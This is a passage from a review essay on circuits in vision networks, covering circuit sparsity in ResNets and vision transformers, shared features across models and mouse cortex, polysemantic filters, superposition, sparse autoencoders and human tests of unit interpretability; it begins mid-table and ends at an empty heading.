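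| Network | Intact | Circuits deleted | Random channels deleted | Channels outside the circuits deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Deleting the circuits lowers the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.35 for random channels and 1.6 for channels outside the circuits. (The last figure is from the paper's table; the text has 1.74.) In ResNet50, deleting the circuits lowers the logit about seven times as much as deleting random channels, but in MobileNetV3, which has the most modern design of the four networks, it lowers it less than twice as much.

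A fall in the logit is also hard to interpret by itself, because if deletion lowered the scores of all 1,000 categories by 10, the network's probabilities wouldn't change. Accuracy would be a better measure, and Kwon and colleagues use it for transformers.

Kwon and colleagues describe the circuits as faithful and complete, but they never ran a circuit alone, so their experiment tests only whether the circuits are necessary. They also don't report how many channels they deleted, so there is no share of channels kept to compare with AlexNet's.

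The method finds small circuits partly because of how its thresholds are set. Kwon and colleagues fit a statistical model to the upper tail of the sensitivity scores, and they recommend starting the tail at the 90th or 95th percentile. In a layer of 512 channels, about 26 lie above the 95th percentile whether or not they stand out from the rest. The threshold for semantic flow is the layer's average, which some channels will nearly always exceed. The procedure would probably find small circuits in an untrained network too.

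One result in ResNet50 hints that the sparsity is real. When Kwon and colleagues lowered the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 70th, which admits more connections, the fall in the logit changed little, from 10.8 to 9.8. They suggest that only a small part of the network is involved in processing any one photograph. But at the 80th percentile the fall was only 6.9, which doesn't fit a smooth trend. The intact network's scores also vary between settings, so the images may not have been the same.

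The scores also limit which kinds of circuit the method can find. Because the method ignores every rise, it leaves out inhibition, which was essential to the dog-head pathways in InceptionV1 and to the way AlexNet's circle detector rejects corners. It will often miss parts of an object too. For example, if a wheel detector's top images are bicycles and trains, they share nothing with a car detector's top images, so the method drops the connection even if the car detector depends on the wheel detector. The search also runs forward from the root, so it finds what later layers do with a feature, whereas Hamblin and colleagues search backward to find how a filter is built.

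### Do ResNets refine instead of assembling?

One early objection to the circuits view was that residual networks work too well. A block in a ResNet computes

$$x_{l+1}=\text{ReLU}\bigl(x_l+F_l(x_l)\bigr),$$

where $x_l$ is the block's input and $F_l$ is the work of its kernels. If $F_l$ is small compared with $x_l$, each block only nudges what it receives. A network with dozens of such blocks would then improve its representation little by little, and a diagram in which wheels and windows combine into a car would describe nothing that happens in it. In 2016, Veit and colleagues gave this picture some support. They removed single blocks from trained ResNets and found that accuracy barely suffered, whereas removing one layer from a VGG network ruined it.

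The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that circuits can be drawn as readable diagrams than to doubt that they are sparse. A filter that slightly adjusts an existing feature can depend on just three kernels as easily as one that assembles a new feature. Refinement also occurs in networks without shortcut connections, such as InceptionV1. Its curve detectors draw mainly on earlier, cruder curve detectors with nearly the same orientation, and this is the best understood circuit in the field.

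The results for ResNet18 count against a strong version of the objection, since Hamblin and colleagues could approximate its filters with sparse circuits. But ResNet18 has only eight blocks, which makes it a mild test of a claim about very deep networks. Five of its eight shortcuts contain no kernels, so pruning can't remove them, and they carry information past the deleted kernels without counting toward the share kept. Also, each circuit imitates the output of a single convolutional filter. For the last filter in a block, that output is what the block adds to the channel, not the feature that has built up there over many blocks.

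Methods that trace channels from block to block have a different problem. Suppose a channel enters a block with a value of 5 and the kernels add 1, so the output is 6. Muting the channel at the entrance lowers the output by about 5 whatever the kernels do, because the shortcut copies the channel's input to the output. Each channel therefore tends to have a strong link to itself in the next block. Rajaram and colleagues draw these links separately in their CLIP diagram.

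In ResNet50, Kwon and colleagues show a circuit for a peacock that looks like gradual refinement, going from blue tones to blue scales and textured surfaces, and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. The method would tend to produce such sequences even if ResNet50 also assembled objects from parts, because the shortcut favours links within a channel and the Semantic Flow Score admits only connections between channels with similar top images. The certified circuits for ResNet-101 don't help settle this, because they list important channels at four points but not the connections between them.

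One could test this directly by measuring, for a curve detector in a deep ResNet, how much of its response is already present in the input to each block and how much the block's kernels add. If the response appears almost entirely in one block, and the kernels there take input from line detectors arranged along an arc, the network assembles curves much as InceptionV1 does. If the response grows by a few per cent in each of ten blocks, the objection holds for that feature. The result may well differ between features. ResNet101 has 33 blocks, so there are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, ways to pass through or around them, and in the gradual case a filter's circuit could spread over a great many of these routes.

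### What changes in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches. Attention heads move information between patches, and blocks called MLPs process each patch separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so the shortcuts are central to the design. These models have no filters made of kernels, and researchers studying their circuits instead look for the components and connections that the network needs to recognise a category.

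Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted ACDC to answer it. When their version, Vi-CD, tests a connection, it replaces the activity there with the activity from a copy of the photograph in which software has painted out the object. On the transformer ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on images of the target category. (As with the certified circuits, accuracy on one category's images can't reveal false alarms.)

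That 10% isn't comparable with 10% of the kernels in AlexNet. Under Vi-CD's rules, ViT-B has only about 2,000 connections, so the circuit has at most about 200. The circuit diagram is this small because each end of a connection is a whole attention head or a whole MLP, and one MLP has about 4.7 million weights.

Circuits found from different samples of images in one category had an overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has redundant paths, and suggest that a search yields one of many plausible circuits. They also found circuits for misleading text in a transformer version of CLIP. Suppressing these reduced the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size had no such effect. So although this model and the CLIP that Rajaram and colleagues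 studied have different architectures, both handle written words in a part of the network that can be suppressed separately.

Kwon and colleagues report a similar contrast. Deleting the circuits they identified lowered the average accuracy of three transformers from 73.6% to 39.7%, while deleting the same number of random units lowered it to 72.8%. The evidence that a few components matter much more than the rest is at least as strong for transformers as for convolutional networks, but it doesn't show how a single feature is built from the image.

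### Do the same features recur?

Olah and colleagues show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They also saw a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. The Places365 result makes it less likely that the features are a quirk of one dataset.

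They were right to call this evidence anecdotal, because they did not count the detectors in each network or run the seven tests they had used in InceptionV1. Both features also come from early layers, which detect the simplest shapes in photographs and so have fewer possible features to learn. The high-low frequency detectors are the stronger evidence of the two, because a shared feature is harder to dismiss when it is unexpected.

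Before the circuits work, researchers had compared networks by matching neurons with correlated responses. In 2015, Li and colleagues trained the same architecture several times from different random starting points and found that some features, but not all, appeared reliably in every copy. They called this phenomenon convergent learning.

Olah and colleagues point out that the weakness of this approach is that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated without being the same feature. In an invented example, dogs appear in 12% of images and other furry animals in 8%. One filter outputs 1 for anything furry, and the other outputs 1 only for dogs. Their correlation is 0.74, although their outputs differ for every cat. A few photographs of cats or an artificial image of fur without an animal would distinguish them.

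Dravid and colleagues made the matching stricter in 2023 by comparing where in an image each unit responds. This removes matches between units that respond to the same photographs but in different places. They found matching units, which they called Rosetta neurons, in models as different as image classifiers and image generators. Their method would not fully separate units that detect fur from units that detect dogs, because fur and dog occupy much the same pixels in a photograph of a dog.

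In the more recent *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues look for shared features that are spread over several units. They train an additional network to express the activity of two large vision models, across many layers, in one common set of sparse features. They then prune these features to a circuit for each category in each model and compare the two models' circuits. The features that both circuits keep, typically a few hundred per pair of models, give 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared features remain in only one model's circuit, and the researchers attribute this to the models weighting the same concepts differently. They also transfer a category from one model to another without training the second model.

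This is the most direct evidence so far that different vision models share circuits as well as features, but it has two limitations. The additional network learns a common vocabulary for both models, so its training strongly favors describing them in shared terms where possible. The circuits also connect the additional network's features rather than the models' own filters, so two models could share these circuits and still have quite different kernels.

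### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

Olah and colleagues thought that the strongest evidence for universality would come from biology. If artificial networks could predict a feature that nobody had yet found in a brain, and someone then found it, coincidence would be hard to believe. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. (Curve detectors could not serve, because neuroscientists already believed that brains have them.)

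*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar. The researchers recorded the activity of many neurons in mice, trained a model to predict each neuron's response to an image, and used the model to design sets of images that differed as much as possible but should all excite the same neuron. Then they showed the images to mice to check the predictions. For some neurons, the images had a common structure. The neuron responded to a fine texture in one part of its field of view and to a fixed, coarse pattern in the other. The texture could shift without changing the response much. The boundary between the two parts tended to line up with the edges of objects.

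The resemblance to InceptionV1's detectors is striking and includes the link with object boundaries, but it isn't exact. In InceptionV1, both sides of the detector seem to draw on unoriented textures, while in the mouse the coarse side is a particular pattern in a particular place. Ding and colleagues also had to use an artificial model to find the images, and this could favour patterns that such models represent easily, although the check in living animals reduces this risk.

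An earlier version of the study, which also used a map of the connections between neurons, reported that neurons tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that feed them. This fits a hierarchy in which each step adds some invariance. The mouse results support the claim that the feature recurs, but they don't show whether the mouse uses the same circuit as InceptionV1, which builds its detectors from separate clusters of fine and coarse inputs.

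### Do the same weights recur?

There is little evidence on this for convolutional networks. Olah and colleagues compared features across their four networks, but not the weights that connect them. Hamblin and colleagues pruned their four networks separately and did not examine whether the circuits resembled each other. Curve detectors would be fairly easy to compare. One could find the early and late curve detectors in VGG19 or a ResNet, multiply out the weights between them, and check whether the positive weights lie along an arc that rotates from one detector to the next. The comparison would have to allow for differences in design. InceptionV1 makes the last step between these detectors with a 5 by 5 grid, which VGG19 can match only by combining two layers of 3 by 3 kernels, so one could compare only the overall pattern of weights after several steps.

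There is better evidence for individual kernels in networks that use depthwise convolutions. A depthwise convolution applies one kernel to each channel without summing the results, and a following layer of 1 by 1 kernels mixes the channels. In 2024, Babaiee and colleagues examined the trained depthwise kernels of many such networks and found that most fall into a few recognisable groups, which look like smooth bumps, differences between bumps, and their derivatives. In 2025, they proposed that these networks converge on only eight basic patterns, up to scaling and a constant shift.

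If that is right, these networks have very similar spatial kernels. But a circuit also depends on which features the kernels connect, and in a depthwise design the 1 by 1 layers determine those connections. Two networks could use the same eight patterns and still combine the channels in completely different ways. Sharing kernels might even make circuits harder to tell apart, because we can learn little about a feature from a kernel that appears everywhere.

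### Convolutional networks that nobody has traced

None of these studies traces circuits in EfficientNet, ConvNeXt or the recent networks with very large kernels, which are closer to current practice than AlexNet or VGG. The kernel-level test stops at ResNet18, and the channel-level tests stop at ResNet101 and MobileNetV3. The weak result for MobileNetV3 is a reason not to assume that newer designs behave like older ones.

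Their layers would also require changes to the method. Each of the first blocks in the smallest standard ConvNeXt has 96 depthwise kernels of 7 by 7 and two layers of 1 by 1 kernels with 73,728 weights in total. The rule for AlexNet implies counting each 1 by 1 weight as a kernel. The depthwise kernels would then make up 0.13% of the total, so a circuit that kept 1% of all kernels could include all 96 or none. ConvNeXt also replaces the ReLU with a smoother function that lets small negative values through, so fewer connections drop out completely on a given image.

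Some blocks in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet multiply each channel by a factor that depends on the whole image. A kernel can therefore have a strong effect for one photograph and almost none for another, even when its own input is the same. A circuit diagram with one fixed thickness per line can't be accurate for both photographs.

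## What happens when one filter responds to unrelated things?

A connection in a circuit diagram is hard to interpret if either of the filters it joins is hard to interpret. One filter in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues label 4e:55, responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. A filter that responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of image, as this one does, is called polysemantic. Images optimised to excite 4e:55 contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the filter doesn't seem to detect a subtle shape that cats and cars share.

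When two connected filters each respond to five unrelated things, the same kernel applies to all 25 combinations. A kernel that usefully links cat eyes to cat faces also passes on the earlier filter's response to cars. Some of the 25 effects may help the network, and others may be side effects that other kernels cancel, but nobody can tell which are which from the kernel alone. The problem grows with depth, since a path through three such filters has 125 combinations.

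### Five features in four filters

The usual explanation for these mixtures is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has filters by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues point to InceptionV1, which has a clean car filter in one layer and spreads the car feature over dog filters in the next. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. The researchers suggest that the mixing saves filters for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

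A small invented example shows how this can work. Four filters each give 1 for a different breed of dog, and a car makes all four give 0.5. Two filters in the next layer read the features back out:

$$\text{car}=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\tfrac12(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4)-\tfrac12\Bigr),\qquad \text{terrier}=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(a_1-\tfrac13(a_2+a_3+a_4)\Bigr).$$

| Image | Output of the four filters | Car reading | Terrier reading |
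|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Husky | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Terrier and husky | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The four filters store five features, and the next layer can recover each of them when it appears alone. But when two breeds appear together, the car reading is the same as it is for a real car.

Geometrically, each feature is a direction in a space with one dimension per filter. In four dimensions, at most four directions can be at right angles to each other. The car direction is at 60 degrees to each dog direction, which is why the readings can interfere. If the network spread the car over 100 dog filters, with an output of 0.1 from each, the angle would be about 84 degrees and the interference much weaker. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of filters,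 so a large layer could in principle hold far more features than filters.

Small networks trained on artificial data store features in superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where the researchers knew the true features in advance, superposition increased as the features became rarer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that superposition began once each feature was present less than about 59% of the time. Below 25%, the networks stored more than two features per dimension.

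But a polysemantic filter isn't proof of superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units also arose by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparsity, even though the network had enough dimensions.

### A hidden common property, or two separate computations?

A filter that responds to cats and cars might be detecting something the two have in common that people overlook. Alternatively, the network might compute the two responses separately and combine them in one output. Hamblin and colleagues saw that pruning could distinguish these hypotheses. If the filter detects a common property, a subcircuit that preserves its response to cats should also preserve its response to cars. If the responses are computed separately, pruning should be able to keep one and remove the other.

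To find suitable filters, they took the 300 photographs that most strongly activated each filter in the sparse AlexNet and recorded how the whole layer responded to each image. A clustering algorithm then searched these responses for separate groups. If it found two, the layer as a whole responded differently to each group of images, although the filter responded strongly to both. The algorithm could return up to 30 groups but rarely found more than two.

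One filter the researchers found, *conv5:9*, responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They scored the kernels separately on terrier images and cylinder images, and extracted subcircuits at 70 sizes, from 50% of the relevant kernels down to 0.5%. The subcircuits extracted for one set of images preserved the filter's responses to that set down to small sizes, but lost its responses to the other set at much larger sizes. The two responses therefore cannot come from the same computation.

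The team then compared the smallest terrier and cylinder subcircuits that kept the average error on their own images below 15%. The two shared their first-layer kernels, which detect edges and simple contrasts, but diverged in the later layers. As a control, they mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them at random into two halves, and extracted a subcircuit for each half. These subcircuits overlapped heavily in every layer, and each preserved the filter's responses to the other half. The responses of a second filter, *conv5:161*, to monkey faces and written text separated in a similar way.

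The overlap in the first layer may be partly due to the method. In the same network, the usual ranking kept almost all first-layer kernels even in circuits with only 10% of the relevant kernels. If two subcircuits each keep 95% of that layer, their overlap there is at least 0.9, whatever they compute. The divergence in later layers is more informative because the ranking removes most of the kernels there.

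Separate subcircuits also don't prove that a filter has unrelated meanings. AlexNet's circle detector has nearly separate subcircuits for arcs at different angles, yet "circle" is a single meaning. As with the arcs, scoring on a narrow set of images might separate two groups that merely look different. The random split cannot test this, because its two halves look alike on average. A better control would compare left-facing and right-facing terriers. If their subcircuits differed as much as those for terriers and cylinders, the separation would reflect the variety of the images more than the filter's meanings.

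Repeating the test on the ordinary AlexNet would also help, because the sparse version was trained with a penalty that favours sparsity, and such penalties are one suspected cause of mixed filters.

In a student project, *Subnetworks and Superposition*, Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan tried a different search on several filters of the sparse AlexNet, including one that responds to both dogs and stripes. They trained a mask to select which weights to keep, instead of ranking components by a saliency score. The mask typically kept 3–7% of the weights and separated the two responses about as well as the best ranking method. But they trained it to make the filter respond to one group of images and not to the rest, so the training may have created some of the separation. The masked networks also sometimes behaved quite differently from the original on images outside the training set.

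### Splitting a filter by its inputs

If different circuits produce a filter's different responses, those circuits can be used to split the filter into parts. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) took the 100 images that most excited each filter in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. For each image, it calculated how much every channel in the layer below contributed to the filter's response, as the channel's activation times the gradient. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into two groups by these contributions, and each group defined a "virtual" filter. A new image is assigned to the virtual filter whose group has the closest average contributions. One filter split into virtual filters for hairy dogs and mazes, and another into virtual filters for lipstick and boars.

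An older method sorted images by the activity of the whole layer, which reflects everything in the photograph. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a filter for vegetation on the horizon. The older method can separate two photographs with the same horizon because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. Neither object changes the contributions if it doesn't affect the filter. When the researchers used CLIP to compare the relevant image patches, PURE's groups were also more uniform and more distinct from each other than the older method's.

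In its main experiments, PURE splits every filter in two, even those that seem to detect only lines or coral, so it can't show how many filters are polysemantic. Its "circuits" are different sets of inputs from the previous layer, whereas the subcircuits of *conv5:9* run all the way back to the image.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split a channel within the network itself. They replaced channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with three channels. One keeps the inputs used for clocks and the shared inputs, and another keeps the inputs used for cauliflowers and the shared inputs. The third keeps only the shared inputs, and the network subtracts it so that they don't count twice. Together the three channels reproduce the original channel exactly.

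Across all the channels split this way, the new channel for a concept had 114% or 125% of the original's activation on images of that concept, and −21% or −9% on images of the other concept. The separation is clean, but the procedure needs category labels and handles only two categories at a time.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels by clustering the contributions, much as PURE does. It then divides each incoming weight among several subunits so that the parts add up to the original. The main experiments use DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The paper compares the subunits with several versions of the sparse autoencoder, the leading alternative.

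| What represents the layer | Coherence of the top images | Variance reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original units | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE's subunits | 64.9 | 100% | 84.3% |

Dividing the weights at random would also reproduce the original perfectly, so a perfect reproduction doesn't by itself show that the subunits are meaningful. The evidence that they are comes from the coherence score, which measures how similar a unit's most activating images are in the model's own representation. The other tests mostly support this, although a panel of AI judges preferred an older matrix factorisation method that reproduced only 57% of the variance.

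DUNE has two limits for the filters in this debate. It works only on linear layers and 1 by 1 kernels, so it can't yet split a filter with 3 by 3 kernels. More fundamentally, it splits each unit separately. It could divide a dog filter into a dog part and a car part, but it would not join the car parts of a hundred dog filters into one car feature. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different units may encode the same concept.

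### Replacing filters with learned directions

A sparse autoencoder can, in principle, recover a feature that a layer has spread over many filters. It describes the layer's activity $x$ at one position in the image as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each with a strength $f_i$ that cannot be negative:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

There are usually several times more directions than filters. In the basic version, training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. In the dog and car example, a car produces an activity of 0.5 in all four filters. The autoencoder could represent this as four dog directions at strength 0.5 each, for a total of 2, or as one car direction at strength 1. Both are exact, so training favours the car direction because its penalty is smaller.

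Liv Gorton applied the method to the five early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, with two to eight times as many directions as filters. Besides curve detectors that fill gaps between the known orientations, the autoencoder found useful directions where the filters had been confusing. It split one conv2d1 filter that the original circuits group could not classify into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex edge patterns. It also split a mixed3b filter that detects boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

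The most revealing case was a filter that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder produced a direction for each curve, but also one for both curves together. Gorton suspected that this combined direction was an autoencoder failure, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The combined direction became weaker and the two single-curve directions became stronger. This fits the view that two separate features share the filter, but it also shows that the penalty affects which features appear. Gorton described the study as a very early report and gave examples rather than a count of how many filters split cleanly into separate features.

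Later work has extended these results more than it has tested them. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic filters had hindered the original project. Gorton had trained sparse autoencoders on one parallel branch at a time in mixed3a and mixed3b, assuming that features would stay within a branch. Bozoukov trained them on whole layers because features turned out to be spread across branches.

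Bozoukov also traced a circuit between learned features. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit that researchers had found by hand, in which left-facing and right-facing detectors feed one general detector. To trace the circuit, he removed a feature and looked for the feature in the next layer that changed most. This method finds the strongest link but doesn't measure how much the later feature's response depends on other features. Like Gorton, he reports chosen examples.

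In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied the method to ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, after training it to recognise aircraft. The autoencoder covers only the network's final stage, so it can suggest features there but not the circuits that build them.

The DINOv2 results are a reason for caution about the basic method. The plain autoencoder's directions were less coherent than the original units, and replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's version lowered accuracy by almost seven percentage points. Newer designs produced much more coherent directions, but all those that beat the original units on coherence lost one to three points of accuracy. These figures come from one layer of a transformer and may not carry over to InceptionV1. Still, the main evidence for InceptionV1 is pictures of well-chosen features,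 which would not have revealed such losses.

### Sparse between filters or between features

Whether a circuit looks sparse depends on what one counts as its parts. In the example with five features, the car filter in the next layer needs all four of its kernels. Deleting one lowers its response to a car from 0.5 to 0.25, so the circuit is as dense as it can be if its parts are kernels. But it is sparse if its parts are features, because a car is the only feature that makes the filter respond when shown alone.

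A circuit in the same layer can also look sparser than it is. Suppose a later filter copies the terrier filter through a single kernel. A circuit diagram would show one line, but the kernel would carry two features, terriers at strength 1 and cars at strength 0.5. The 13 kernels of AlexNet's *conv3:56* could also carry more than 13 connections between features if the filters they connect are polysemantic.

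Whether the filter looks sparse also depends on whether we count weights or effects. If we multiply out the weights between the example's features, the later car filter receives 1 from the car direction and 0.5 from each of the four dog directions. The bias of −0.5 cancels the input from any one dog direction. The filter therefore has five inputs if we count weights, and it looks sparse only when we look at what makes it respond.

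Some of AlexNet's filters may have deteriorated so quickly under pruning partly because they are polysemantic. A circuit for the whole of *conv5:9* has to contain the kernels for both terriers and cylinders, so it must be larger than either subcircuit. If a filter had ten meanings, each with a separate circuit using 5% of the network, it could need up to half of the network.

Counting learned features instead of filters also changes the total used to calculate the share of inputs a circuit keeps. Mixed3a in InceptionV1 has 256 filters. With eight learned features per filter, a feature in the next layer would have 2,048 possible inputs. A circuit that uses 20 of them keeps about 1%, while one that uses 20 of the 256 filters keeps 7.8%, although both have the same number of connections. A low share kept between learned features is therefore weak evidence of a simpler circuit.

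The learned features also have connections to the filters. An autoencoder can use every filter in the layer to compute the strength of one feature's direction, and these connections are dense if the feature is spread over many filters. A diagram with a single line between two features leaves them out. Filters in one branch contribute about 40% of the size of Bozoukov's animal-face direction, and the other branches contribute the rest. Tracing that feature back to the pixels through the actual kernels would therefore involve all the branches.

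Larger units are also possible. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trains a model to use mixed3b's activity for one image to predict its activity for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of that image. One learned feature can then represent a family, such as curves at every orientation. The circuit for such a family might have very few parts, but each part would represent many kernels.

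None of these studies prunes the same convolutional network once between filters and once between learned features, with the same standard of faithfulness. It is therefore unclear whether replacing filters with learned features would make most of the circuits in AlexNet or InceptionV1 smaller.

### Are the learned directions artefacts?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to produce a sparse description whether or not the network uses one. Suppose two features always appear together, each with strength 1, in two different filters. Describing them separately gives a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single direction that combines them gives √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty favours the combination even if later kernels use the two features for different purposes. Heap and colleagues, cited by Hesse and colleagues, also reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find readable features in transformers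 with random weights. Readable features therefore need to be compared with an untrained network, just as small circuits do.

One reply is that changing the features changes what the network does. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should check their interpretations by experiment. Each feature comes with example photographs and a direction that researchers can adjust to see how the output changes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) cites earlier causal tests as a sign that the features capture genuine computational structure.

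Causal tests rule out features that have no influence on a network's output. A stricter test is whether changing a feature has a specific effect, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on a model that writes captions for photographs. They suppressed the units for one object, such as a cake, and checked whether the caption still mentioned everything else. At several levels of removal, suppressing DUNE's subunits kept more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing the original units or the features of the best autoencoders. This supports splitting units, but it doesn't support the particular directions that autoencoders learn.

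Statistical controls are another possible answer. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes limiting the share of false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that vary together as the features do but carry no extra information about the outcome. A feature counts as real only if it clearly outperforms its knockoff. This could remove features that seem to matter only by chance, but a useful feature might still combine two that the network handles separately.

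In the comparison on DINOv2, the directions from three training runs of an autoencoder designed to be stable were 87% similar on average, and DUNE's subunits reached 92%. This stability is also somewhat reassuring, but an autoencoder with a consistent bias would produce the same errors in every run.

The evidence from *conv5:9*, channel 1660 and PURE comes from the network's own weights and gradients, not from an autoencoder. These studies found that different inputs drive one filter's different responses. The objection therefore applies to the particular directions an autoencoder finds as replacements for filters, not to the claim that some filters are poor units.

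The missing curve detectors are an unusually good test case because they can be checked against drawn curves, which were not part of the autoencoder's training. A direction that responds to curves at exactly the orientations where no filter does is unlikely to be pure noise. But if Fel and colleagues are right that InceptionV1 represents orientation as one continuous structure, an autoencoder could place a curve detector at almost any angle, and the new detectors would be convenient points on a circle rather than features the network keeps separate. Training a second autoencoder from a different starting point would help decide between these views. If the new detectors appeared at the same angles each time, those angles would probably reflect something about the network.

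## Is a sparse circuit simple enough for a person to understand?

Replacing mixed filters with cleaner features makes the parts of a circuit easier to name, but someone still has to work out what the parts do together. The number of connections is only a rough guide to how hard that is.

### Small but hard, large but easy

Take a circuit that reads one brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes

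$$T(x)=2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-4\,\text{ReLU}\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

A circuit with few weights can still be hard to understand. Suppose a circuit's input is brightness $x$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as $x$ reaches 1. That takes four weights and is easy to describe. If the output passes through the same step nine more times, the circuit has 40 weights, fewer than five 3 by 3 kernels contain, but its output rises and falls 512 times between black and white. A change of 0.001 in brightness can take the output from 0 to nearly 1. The rule is still easy to write down, but nobody could tell from looking at a photograph whether the circuit will respond. If each step had slightly different weights, writing down the rule would mean listing all 40.

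A filter that averages the brightness of 10,000 pixels needs 10,000 weights, but the weights are all equal, and "average brightness" describes the filter completely. The handmade curve detectors are understandable for much the same reason, since most of their 50,000 parameters belong to rotated copies of one pattern.

Training probably seldom produces anything like the zigzag, because a response that jumps with every tiny change in brightness would be useless for recognising objects. Polysemantic filters are the more realistic obstacle to understanding. Because a small circuit can still be hard to follow, researchers have to measure understanding separately from size. The most direct way is to ask people to predict what a network will do.

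### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first controlled test on the middle layers of a network, using InceptionV1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people reference images for one filter, then asked which of two new photographs strongly excited it, so guessing would give 50%. People were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations as references. The researchers had included ordinary photographs that excite the filter only as a baseline, but with these as references people were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

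The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. Experts did no better than lay people. Filters that researchers had chosen as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, which partly answers the worry that published examples are unrepresentative.

However, people can do well on this task with only a shallow understanding of the filter. If all nine reference images contain dogs and only one of the two photographs does, people can choose correctly without knowing whether the filter responds to snouts, fur or grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a filter and made two copies, each with a different region covered by a square of that region's average colour.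 One square lowered the response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excited the filter more.

Of the 323 people recruited online, those who saw no reference images scored 60%, perhaps because they could reasonably guess that covering the main object matters most. Feature visualizations raised the score to about 68%, and other reference images, including natural photographs, raised it to 66–67%. People therefore learned fairly well which photographs a filter prefers, but much less about which part of the photograph it needs. Readers of a circuit diagram need to know that part, because if they mistake a grass detector for a dog detector, the kernels leading out of it will seem to make no sense.

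*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that units were no clearer in larger and more accurate networks, even though these have more room to give each feature its own unit. The study used the easier, two-photograph task and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Scores with natural photographs were around 80% for all nine. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse.

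They also varied the difficulty for two of the networks. In the main experiment, people chose between the photographs that excite the unit most and least in ImageNet. When the researchers used images from the 99th percentile of activation instead, scores with natural references dropped sharply and scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance. The curve detector that the OpenAI group studied most closely fires in about 11% of cases, so most of the images it responds to lie outside the top 1%. People who know a unit only from its extreme examples may be unable to predict most of its responses.

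### Newer measurements

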